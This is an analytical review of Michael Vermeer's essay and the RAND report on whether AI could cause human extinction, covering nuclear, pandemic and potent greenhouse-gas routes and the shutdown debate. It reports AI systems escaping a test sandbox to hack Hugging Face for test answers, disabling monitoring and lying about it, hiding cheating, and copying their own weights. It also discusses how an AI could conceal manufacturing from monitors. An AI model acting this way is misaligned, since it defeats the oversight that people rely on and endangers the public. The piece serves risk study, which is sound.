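# Michael Vermeer's essay "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?"

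## What is the essay, and what question did it set out to answer?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion essay published in Scientific American in May 2025, Michael J. D. Vermeer argues that it would be very hard for artificial intelligence (AI) to kill every human. He does not rule it out, because two of the three methods he and his colleagues examined, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, might kill everyone.

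Vermeer is a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation and holds a doctorate in chemistry. According to Lawfare's *Michael Vermeer*, he studies science and technology policy for criminal justice, homeland security and national defense, and is an expert in the cybersecurity risks of quantum computing. RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan public policy research organization in Santa Monica, California. Much of its reputation comes from the Cold War, when its analysts helped develop strategies for preventing nuclear catastrophe.

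The essay is about a thousand words long and condenses a longer study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (the RAND report), which RAND published on 6 May 2025, the day the essay went online. Vermeer wrote the report with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, and describes the team as a scientist (himself), an engineer and a mathematician. Moon is the mathematician, which leaves Lathrop as the engineer. Moon's RAND profile also lists *The Ecology of AI Risk*, which proposes assessing the dangers of AI with indicators borrowed from theoretical ecology. Lathrop's RAND publications cover military drones, the secure use of AI in biology and the Chinese army's thinking about AI.

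### The debate behind it

Vermeer begins with warnings from AI researchers, which he doubts. Researchers have said in surveys that human extinction is a plausible outcome of AI development, and hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer dates the statement to 2024, an error that remains uncorrected in the magazine's print and web texts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released it in May 2023, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the correct chronology. The error doesn't weaken his argument.

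Vermeer's first reaction to the statement is that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom. The study tests that comparison, since disease and nuclear weapons are two of the means the team imagined an AI using.

RAND had no settled view on whether AI threatens humanity. In March 2024, *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, an issue of its policy newsletter, described a panel at which five RAND researchers discussed the dangers of AI. They disagreed, as The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not think AI currently poses an irreversible threat. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it threatens humanity's future, and Edward Geist was unsure.

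Some of what they said comes close to the later study. Kalra was confident because "we are an incredibly resilient species", which is close to the idea that Vermeer's team set out to test. Alstott worried that smallpox could return, because a lack of knowledge had held back would-be makers of biological weapons and AI could supply it. Geist said that existing nuclear weapons could probably not cause extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that might, if it really wanted to. By October 2024, RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) also included AI as one of six threats, alongside asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

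Vermeer still worried about AI in general, despite his doubts about extinction. Four months after the essay, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control, and they urged policymakers to act before robots become widespread. Lathrop co-wrote that paper too. It is mainly about US national security, which an attack could threaten without killing everyone.

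### The starting hypothesis

The three researchers tried to disprove the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe them out with any tools it might conceivably have. They put their doubts aside and worked out how an AI could do it.

Vermeer's team took three dangers commonly regarded as threats to humanity's existence (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and asked how an AI might exploit each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article published the same day as the essay, describes the work as simulations and war games. Vermeer describes a simpler analysis of what each danger could physically do to the human population and what an AI would need to use it.

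A single good example would disprove the claim that no such scenario exists, so the researchers did not have to survey every conceivable danger. But the word "conclusively" makes a good example hard to find. The scenario has to kill everyone, including people in the last isolated village, and an AI has to be able to bring it about. Any remaining doubt on either point counts in favor of the hypothesis.

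The verdicts in the RAND report, several of which The Sociable quotes, illustrate how the researchers applied the standard. For nuclear weapons, they found "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction, so the hypothesis stood. For disease, they could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", which admits uncertainty but does not refute the hypothesis. They described only the heating of the climate with powerful industrial gases as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and even there they found it unclear what part AI would play.

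The hypothesis was therefore in real doubt, but whether it was disproved depends on how strictly one reads "conclusively". Vermeer never says outright in the essay that it was. He calls pandemics a "plausible" extinction threat, which is a lower standard than the team had set itself.

The hypothesis also covers any tools an AI might have, while the team examined three. Success with any one of them would have refuted the hypothesis, but failure with all three would not have ruled out a fourth, such as the nanotechnology that some of the most alarmed writers expect a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to use. Vermeer writes only that a refutation would mean AI *might* pose a real extinction risk. He is right to be cautious, because a workable plan can exist without anyone being likely to carry it out.

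### Two wordings of the essay

Vermeer started from a skeptic's hypothesis, and he states this more openly in one version of the essay than in the others. Scientific American's contributor page, *Michael J.D. Vermeer*, gives the essay's online date and the label "Opinion". The essay later appeared in the September 2025 print issue. Between the two publications, a mirror site saved a copy under the date July 2025, crediting it to a different outlet, Common Dreams, but giving a Scientific American web address as its origin. In that copy, which has the earlier text of *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) writes that RAND takes big threats seriously, "so I, skeptical about AI's human extinction potential, proposed a project".

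The words about being skeptical are missing from that sentence in Vermeer's print text and in the text now on the magazine's website. In both, he says only that he and his co-workers take big threats to humanity seriously and that this is why he proposed the project.

A mislabeled mirror is weak evidence by itself, but another source gives it some support. RAND put a copy of the essay on its own site, and in June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, quoted from that copy in a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). One quoted line, "We swallowed any of our AI skepticism", matches the mirror, while the magazine's current text reads "We swallowed our AI skepticism". The earlier wording was therefore public within weeks of publication. The reply does not quote the sentence in which Vermeer proposes the project,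 so the mirror is still the only source for the phrase "I, skeptical".

If anything, the revision is more open about the team's attitude, because it changes "any of our AI skepticism", which leaves open whether there was any, to "our AI skepticism". Another change is more likely to mislead. In the earlier text, Vermeer writes that the starting hypothesis "was that humans were too adaptable", too plentiful and too dispersed for AI to wipe out. In the current text, he writes that humans "are simply too adaptable", without a reminder that this is the hypothesis being tested, so someone reading quickly could take it for a finding.

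The authors were skeptics who expected to find no threat, so their admission that they cannot exclude one carries more weight than it would from people who had been worried all along. But as skeptics, they also chose a demanding standard of proof.

### The limits on the question

Vermeer uses "extinction" to mean the death of every human being. He writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was "not enough for us", and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. Under this definition, an AI that killed billions but left some survivors would have failed to cause extinction.

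This is narrower than what many people in the debate have in mind. An existential risk is a risk either of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the second can happen with most people still alive. At the RAND panel, Boudreaux said that humans might die, or might stop engaging in meaningful activity and lose their connection to one another, and he counted both as existential. Others worry mainly about loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, whether or not anyone has died. The team did not treat loss of control as an outcome in its own right, which became a main complaint of the essay's critics. Vermeer blurs the terms once, when he says that forecasters have tried to estimate "existential risk" and then gives their figure for extinction.

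The team also assumed, for the sake of analysis, that an AI would try to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed. Much of the worry about AI concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and how bad the unintended aims would be. Vermeer's team avoided this dispute by making the assumption, which kept the analysis on matters that a physical scientist can calculate, such as the effects of warheads or the quantity of a gas. "Very hard" therefore describes the difficulty of the task for an AI already set on it. The essay does not estimate how likely an AI is to try.

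The essay also does not estimate the probability of extinction. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and some people regard a takeover by a superintelligence as nearly certain. His team was "skeptical of the value of predictions like these for policymaking and risk reduction". He does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that officials can't do anything in particular with a risk estimate of 5 percent, though they could at least look for the factories if they learned that one route to extinction depends on secretly manufacturing certain gases.

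People still use such numbers. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The same month, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Anthropic researchers said publicly that the chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade was not zero.

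These figures lend the team's doubts some support, because they do not all measure the same thing. Things can go really, really badly without everyone dying, and a risk over one decade differs from a risk up to 2100. But a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety and how much on asteroids needs some sense of how the dangers compare, and it is difficult to compare "very hard" with anything. The numbers Vermeer does offer are counts of warheads, survivors and megatons of gas, not probabilities.

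## Why would killing everyone be hard, and which routes could not be ruled out?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 99 percent of them would leave 82 million. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. His team examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. In each, most of the difficulty lies in reaching the last survivors.

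### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer is most reassuring about nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in nine countries, he expects some people would survive. His count is consistent with that of Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who track nuclear arsenals and put the total at about 12,500 in 2023, with almost nine-tenths in Russia and the United States. The total has changed little since then and is down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s.

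Nuclear weapons could kill in three main ways: explosions, radioactive fallout and nuclear winter. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, because people are too numerous and spread out. Fallout would poison a great deal of land, but there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, so crops would fail and people would starve. Vermeer responds that even if an AI chose its targets to produce as much smoke as possible, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

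The comparison doesn't show how much ash humans could withstand. That impact, by an object about ten kilometers wide, shows only what one very large disaster did to other species 66 million years ago, and a smaller amount of ash might still be too much for humans. Researchers also disagree about whether humans would survive a similar impact today. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), thinks it would threaten humanity with extinction, while Jean-Marc Salotti argued in 2022 that some people would survive.

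Studies of famine give Vermeer better support. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Jon Reisner and colleagues, who modeled the fires differently, predicted less soot and a milder effect on the climate. Even the higher of Xia's estimates leaves around 3 billion people alive. An AI that fired every arsenal at once, aiming to kill as many people as possible, might cause more deaths than a war between two countries, but it would have to cause far more to kill everyone.

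The RAND researchers also considered three ways an AI could bring about a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's summary of their report. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive leaders into a strike with political disinformation or false technical data. Or it might take control without permission through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards were weak. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

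The researchers did not rule out AI starting a nuclear war. Their conclusion about extinction also depends on "existing constraints", including the size of today's arsenals. With 70,000 warheads, the argument about farmland would be weaker, a concern Edward Geist also raised at RAND's 2024 panel. Vermeer hedges in the essay, writing that a full nuclear attack would "most likely" fall short of killing everyone.

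### Disease

Natural plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to causing human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that epidemics killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists arrived. No well-documented case comes closer to the scale Vermeer has in mind.

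Vermeer's example is a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. One person in 10,000 would survive, or about 820,000 out of 8.2 billion. Each additional nine cuts the number of survivors to a tenth, so 99.999 percent leaves 82,000 and 99.9999 percent leaves 8,200. To leave only 4,000, close to Vermeer's minimum, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995 percent of people, or all but one in two million.

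These figures treat survivors as a single group, but their chances of recovering depend heavily on where they are. If 4,000 people survived at random around the world, a city of ten million would have about five of them, and most survivors would probably never meet enough others to rebuild a population. Humanity could therefore die out even if more than a few thousand people survived. But a few thousand who already lived together on an island the disease never reached would have a much better chance.

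Isolated communities are the main obstacle to killing everyone with a pandemic. Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to be almost 100 percent lethal, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But lethality only measures deaths among people who catch the disease, so a pandemic that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million people alive. Communities faced with such a pandemic would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means.

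An AI that used a pandemic to kill people might be unable to kill everyone. The RAND authors, quoted in The Sociable, expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down". If the AI still relied on human workers for electricity and repairs, the pandemic would kill them before the AI had killed the people who were hardest to reach.

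The essay makes a stronger claim about disease than the RAND report does. Vermeer's word "plausible" suggests that the researchers saw a believable path to killing everyone, while the report's "cannot rule out" means that they found no obstacle they were sure would prevent it. The report's wording fits the evidence better, because Vermeer leaves the problem of isolated communities unsolved in the essay.

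Other researchers have not settled the question either. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that the chance of engineered disease killing everyone was extremely low, but they did not rule it out. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics over the coming century as high as 1 in 30. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction.

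### Heating the climate

Vermeer does not think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change. As the tropics became unlivable, people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, also think the direct risk of extinction from warming is very low.

Luke Kemp and colleagues are less sure. They argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases, and that warming could aggravate other dangers. In one such case, modelled by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, carbon dioxide at about three times today's level breaks up a common type of low cloud, which adds a further 8°C of warming. Schneider's team stressed how uncertain this result was. Such warming would be terrible, but the poles would still be cooler than the rest of the world.

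Vermeer is mainly concerned about other gases, which trap far more heat per ton than carbon dioxide. Industry can make them in large quantities, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. His team concluded that a few hundred million tons would heat the Earth until people had nowhere left to live. People emit around 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide every year, about a hundred times that amount.

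Living on a remote island may protect people from nuclear war or a pandemic, but it wouldn't protect them from a disaster of this kind, which would affect the whole atmosphere. The gases would also last too long for survivors to wait for them to clear. Vermeer does not discuss whether a small group could survive in sealed, cooled shelters. They would have to keep their machines running for centuries with no outside supply of parts, so the omission probably doesn't change his conclusion much.

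Vermeer points out that a few hundred megatons of these gases is less than the mass of plastic that humans produce each year. Making that much is physically possible. But the plastics industry is one of the largest in the world, with factories in many countries, and nobody could build anything comparable without attracting attention. According to The Sociable, the RAND authors thought that an AI would have to conceal its intentions, its actions and their effects. The effects may be the hardest to hide, because scientists continually measure the temperature and composition of the air. If they noticed the gases early enough, governments could close the factories. Vermeer does not say how long production would take, which would greatly affect the chance of catching it.

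It is also unclear why deliberately heating the climate should count as a danger from AI. The RAND authors called it "a true extinction threat", but they were describing what the gases could do, whoever made them. A government with enough chemical plants could in principle do the same without any AI. In the report, the authors were unsure what part AI would play. Vermeer leaves that doubt out of his essay and simply imagines an AI that evades international monitoring and orchestrates the production. Someone who read only the essay would think the team had found a way for AI to kill everyone.

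### Did the starting hypothesis survive?

The starting hypothesis was that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario, because humans are adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

The claim narrowly holds if "conclusively" is read strictly. The powerful gases came closest to refuting it, because they would kill everyone and the only thing missing was a convincing account of the AI's part. That is presumably why the authors called them a "potential" falsification.

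Humanity's numbers, adaptability and dispersal are a good reason to doubt that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, and a fairly good reason to doubt that disease could, but they would not help if the gases left no habitable place. If someone could show how an AI would get the gases made without being stopped, the hypothesis would be false. On this route, people are protected by the difficulty of doing something so large in secret.

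That protection is less dependable. The amount of farmland will not change much, but the difficulty of secret manufacturing depends on how well governments watch the chemical industry and on what AI systems can do, which is improving quickly. Vermeer's "very hard" therefore partly reflects conditions in 2025. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also objects that an AI already in control of the world would have many other routes to extinction.

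### Combining the routes

In the essay, Vermeer judges each route separately. The RAND report goes a little further, saying that a capable adversary might realistically "employ multiple methods together". In the report's example, as given by The Sociable, a disease might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

Combining two threats would clearly be more dangerous than using either alone, since people who are safe from one may be exposed to the other. But the combination would still be least effective against the survivors who are the greatest obstacle for an AI, those in small, remote communities. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying concentrations of people, and the AI would first have to find these communities. It would also need working weapons and communications after most of the people who maintained them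 had died.

The authors' second reason to worry about partial success was that a small population living among the ruins of society would be less able to cope with the next natural catastrophe. They thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to revive the species. This is in tension with the essay, in which a few thousand survivors count as a failure for the AI.

Humanity's long history gives some grounds for the more hopeful view. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans and their close relatives have lasted to calculate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any given year. For most of that time the population was small and had no modern technology. But those people knew how to live off the land, and the land was in good condition. Survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic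 might have neither advantage, so their risk of extinction may be higher than that estimate.

### How the Lancet Commission ranks the same dangers

In October 2026, a large international study classified some of these dangers very differently. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet, identified 17 threats to human health between now and 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission saw "extinction potential" in two of them: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including its use to create new biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable.

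The commission placed climate change and naturally occurring pandemics in a lower group of 15 major threats, along with obesity, smoking and air pollution. A threat qualified for that group if better policy could prevent the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life. The commission's 17 threats do not include deliberately heating the climate with potent greenhouse gases, the only route the RAND team called a true extinction threat. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century.

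The commission agrees with Vermeer that neither ordinary warming nor natural disease is an extinction threat. Both also take engineered disease seriously, although the commission was thinking of people who misuse AI and Vermeer of an AI that acts on its own.

The RAND team and the commission seem to disagree about nuclear war, which the RAND team dismissed and the commission put in its highest category. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard each applied. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) quotes Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the commission, on a "non-zero risk of human extinction". A war that "most likely" leaves survivors can still carry such a risk, so Vermeer could accept Kanem's statement without changing his own. The commission is also concerned about famine, as bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) explains,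 while Vermeer's few sentences on nuclear winter are about ash, not about how survivors would feed themselves.

Unlike Vermeer, the commission reported probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance at 0.4 percent, and AI specialists put it at 3 percent. Anderson traced both figures to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. The figures therefore predate both the RAND report and ChatGPT. Anderson contrasted them with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10 percent.

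## What would an AI need to do it, and should its development be stopped?

Vermeer says an AI would need four things to kill everyone. It would need to aim for extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the danger, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions long enough to succeed. And it would have to keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

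Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any of the four requirements would fail. An AI without the goal of killing everyone would have no reason to pursue survivors on remote islands. Without control of physical systems, it could only communicate. If it couldn't deceive people, they would notice its preparations and stop them. If it relied on human engineers, killing them would cut off its own electricity.

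This reasoning works well for disease, where the isolated communities come last, but less well for the powerful greenhouse gases. According to The Sociable, the RAND report gives only three minimum capabilities for that route: the AI must organize the manufacturing, conceal it and want extinction. Vermeer's fourth requirement, surviving without people, isn't on the list and probably doesn't need to be. The gases would go on heating the planet for centuries whether or not the AI was still running, so it could finish its work while human engineers kept the power on. Vermeer therefore seems to overstate this requirement for the one route that his team called a true extinction threat.

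### Accidental extinction and unintended AI

Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios "could happen by accident", but also that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". These claims are consistent. Killing everyone would take a long, deliberate effort by the AI or by someone using it, but developers might build an AI capable of that effort without intending to, because they can't fully predict what their systems will learn.

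The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how an AI system can learn a goal that nobody gave it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. This agent is very different from one that wants to kill people, and the experiment shows only that training can instill the wrong goal without any outward sign until conditions change.

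A person could also give an AI the aim. The safety report considers the possibility that someone will instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

According to The Sociable, the RAND team reasoned that nobody could accidentally heat the climate enough to cause human extinction, because doing so would require hiding from human observers. That is true as long as the observers could intervene. If people had already lost control, an AI would not need to hide, and it might make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product of some project. Humans have unintentionally wiped out many species this way. The team's requirement that the AI must want extinction therefore assumes that people can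 still interfere.

### The evidence in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. The report used evidence published before December 2025, and some of that evidence has quickly become outdated. For example, it noted that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but also that the length of task an agent could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, that length would more than triple in a year.

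*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a more recent review, has the same difficulty because it appeared in October but covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating reflects the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial test settings, and does not mean that the risk is small.

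In July 2026, it emerged that an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, to get the answers to the test.

Experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Scientific American, quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who thought it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, disagreed, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. But he distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own.

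The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, took a graver view in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. It saw neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

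On Vermeer's first requirement, there is now real evidence of misalignment, but these findings show AIs aiming to cheat on tests, a much smaller aim than killing everyone. Some theorists reply that the final aim matters less than it seems, since almost any aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The October review found no evidence against that argument, partly because such behavior might appear only in more capable systems.

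The break-in is also relevant to whether an AI could control physical systems. Woodward was struck that the agent could combine several weaknesses and continue into a live system, although it invented no wholly new method of attack. But OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards for the test, and the disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. An AI that can get into a company's servers can't necessarily run a chemical plant, let alone an industry of them.

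People may give an AI access to critical systems, so it might not have to break in. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that high-risk uses of AI in these systems are increasing, and so is the danger that people rely on it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that competition may push companies to cut back on safeguards, such as limits on what a system is allowed to do.

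There is more evidence about deception. In laboratory tests, AI models have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a co-chair of the UN panel, said in September 2026 that agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

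These deceptions were small compared with the one Vermeer has in mind. To make the greenhouse gases in secret, an AI would have to fool whole governments, probably for years. On the other hand, researchers may be catching only the clumsy attempts at deception. Models now regularly recognize when someone is testing them, so a reassuring test result is harder to trust.

Surviving without people looks like the hardest requirement to meet. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it identified as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. Models tested in 2025 could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. Even an AI with copies on a million servers would depend on people to run the power stations and replace broken parts.

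The RAND authors wrote that an AI would need human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. Robots could in principle replace human help, but the AI would need a great many of them, along with mines, power stations and factories that could keep making spare parts after everyone was dead. A robot's success at separate tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI could do without people. Unfortunately, robotics is the requirement that matters least for the gases.

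### What Vermeer recommends

Vermeer suggests reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would make people safer whether the danger came from an AI, a government or a terrorist group, so a government could adopt them without taking a position on AI.

Some of these measures would reduce the risk of extinction more than others. Limits on powerful greenhouse gases seem the most useful, because extreme warming is the threat that people's dispersal and adaptability can't protect them from. Better pandemic surveillance would give isolated communities more time to cut themselves off. Reducing nuclear arsenals could save an enormous number of lives, but Vermeer's team had already concluded that today's arsenals were probably too small to cause extinction. The best argument for reductions as a way to prevent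 extinction is that they would keep arsenals from growing large enough to cause it.

Vermeer also recommends investing in AI safety research, even to people who don't believe that AI could cause extinction. He reasons that developing AI responsibly will also reduce less serious but more certain harms. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Joshua Saxe, a cybersecurity specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment. That would have prevented a fairly minor theft, and it is also an obvious precaution with a far more dangerous system.

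A company can make a chatbot more accurate without learning anything about whether a more capable model would behave differently when it knew nobody was watching. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible has less reason to pay for research on that question. Vermeer's argument therefore gives skeptics a reason to support some safety research, but perhaps not as much as someone worried about extinction would want.

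The essay's advice also leaves out an obvious measure. Since an AI would need control of key physical systems, people could keep AI away from those systems, or at least limit what it can do there without human approval.

### The argument against a shutdown

Vermeer then asks whether the possibility of extinction means that people should stop developing AI altogether. The precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a dangerous activity until someone shows it to be safe, seems to imply that they should. Vermeer says no, and his argument has four steps:

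1. A shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI.
2. People do care about them a great deal.
3. The catastrophe is possible but "highly uncertain".
4. People therefore shouldn't give up the benefits to avoid it, even though it would be as serious as extinction.

The first step is false as stated. Someone can care a great deal about the benefits of AI and still favor a shutdown if they think the danger is greater, just as many people who enjoy flying would refuse to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The decision depends on how the benefits compare with the risk, and the second step, that people value the benefits, doesn't settle that.

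So the argument depends on what "highly uncertain" means. If it means that extinction is very unlikely, the benefits might well outweigh the risk, but Vermeer's team declined to estimate the probability. The team's findings are closer to another meaning, that nobody knows how likely extinction is, and in that case nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

Suppose, with a number made up for illustration, that AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths would be 82 million, which is an average over a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be 820,000, and with 1 in a million, 8,200. Vermeer's "highly uncertain" could describe any of these chances, and a reasonable government would respond to them very differently. The calculation also leaves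 out everyone who would have lived later, a loss that many philosophers consider the worst part of extinction.

Vermeer's side of the argument can be estimated the same way, because a shutdown could kill people too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, again for illustration, that new medicines and other benefits of AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths. A ten-year shutdown would then lead to 6 million deaths, which equals the expected deaths from an extinction risk of about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400. The shutdown would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that.

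The benefit of a shutdown depends on how much risk it would remove, which may be much less than the total. The Lancet Commission reported superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, well above the break-even point in this example. But a ten-year pause might eliminate only a tenth of that risk, because some countries might cheat or developers might resume with the same problems unsolved. The pause would then save about 3.3 million expected lives and lose 6 million. If researchers used the time to make AI much safer, the pause could easily save more lives than it lost.

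Another point in Vermeer's favor is that the precautionary principle is a poor guide when both choices might do grave harm. AI might help people detect a pandemic or develop a vaccine in time, so stopping its development could increase other dangers. A rule that lets any possibility of extinction, however remote, override every benefit would also forbid a great many things.

These are good reasons not to accept a shutdown automatically, but they don't establish Vermeer's conclusion that a shutdown would be wrong. For that, he would need at least a rough idea of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or an argument that a shutdown would reduce it very little.

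Vermeer's later work makes waiting look more dangerous. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published six months after the essay, concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, which makes prevention paramount. Many participants in a crisis exercise also thought current capabilities insufficient, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote. If people could reliably stop a rogue AI after the fact, they could more safely enjoy the benefits of AI and deal with problems as they arose, but Vermeer now doubts that they could. This doesn't commit him to a shutdown, since there are other ways to prevent such a crisis, but it makes the consequences of being wrong more serious.

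### Short of a total halt

Vermeer considers only whether to "shut it all down", which is the easiest form of restriction to argue against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a narrower choice about where to use AI. Keeping AI out of critical systems would give up some benefits, while allowing it everywhere would increase the danger if safeguards failed. In some cases the loss looks small. For example, keeping AI out of nuclear launches would still let people use it to look for new medicines.

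In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed to the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and multiple layers of safeguards that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use to manage their risks. AI companies could adopt all of these while continuing to develop AI. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, warned that such practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

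RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose another approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disasters as AI develops, whatever course it takes, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow progress toward it. This would partly involve making the AI industry more resilient and preparing for adversaries' military use of AI. The strategy would preserve the benefits Vermeer wants to keep, but it is mainly a plan for dealing with other countries and would do less about an AI that its own developers couldn't control.

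## How did people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger respond?

Few people seem to have published a response to Vermeer's essay. *Readers Respond to the September 2025 Issue*, Scientific American's letters column for the issue that carried it, has five letters, none of them about AI. AI safety researchers know of the RAND report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) both list it in their references, though that doesn't show whether their authors agree with it.

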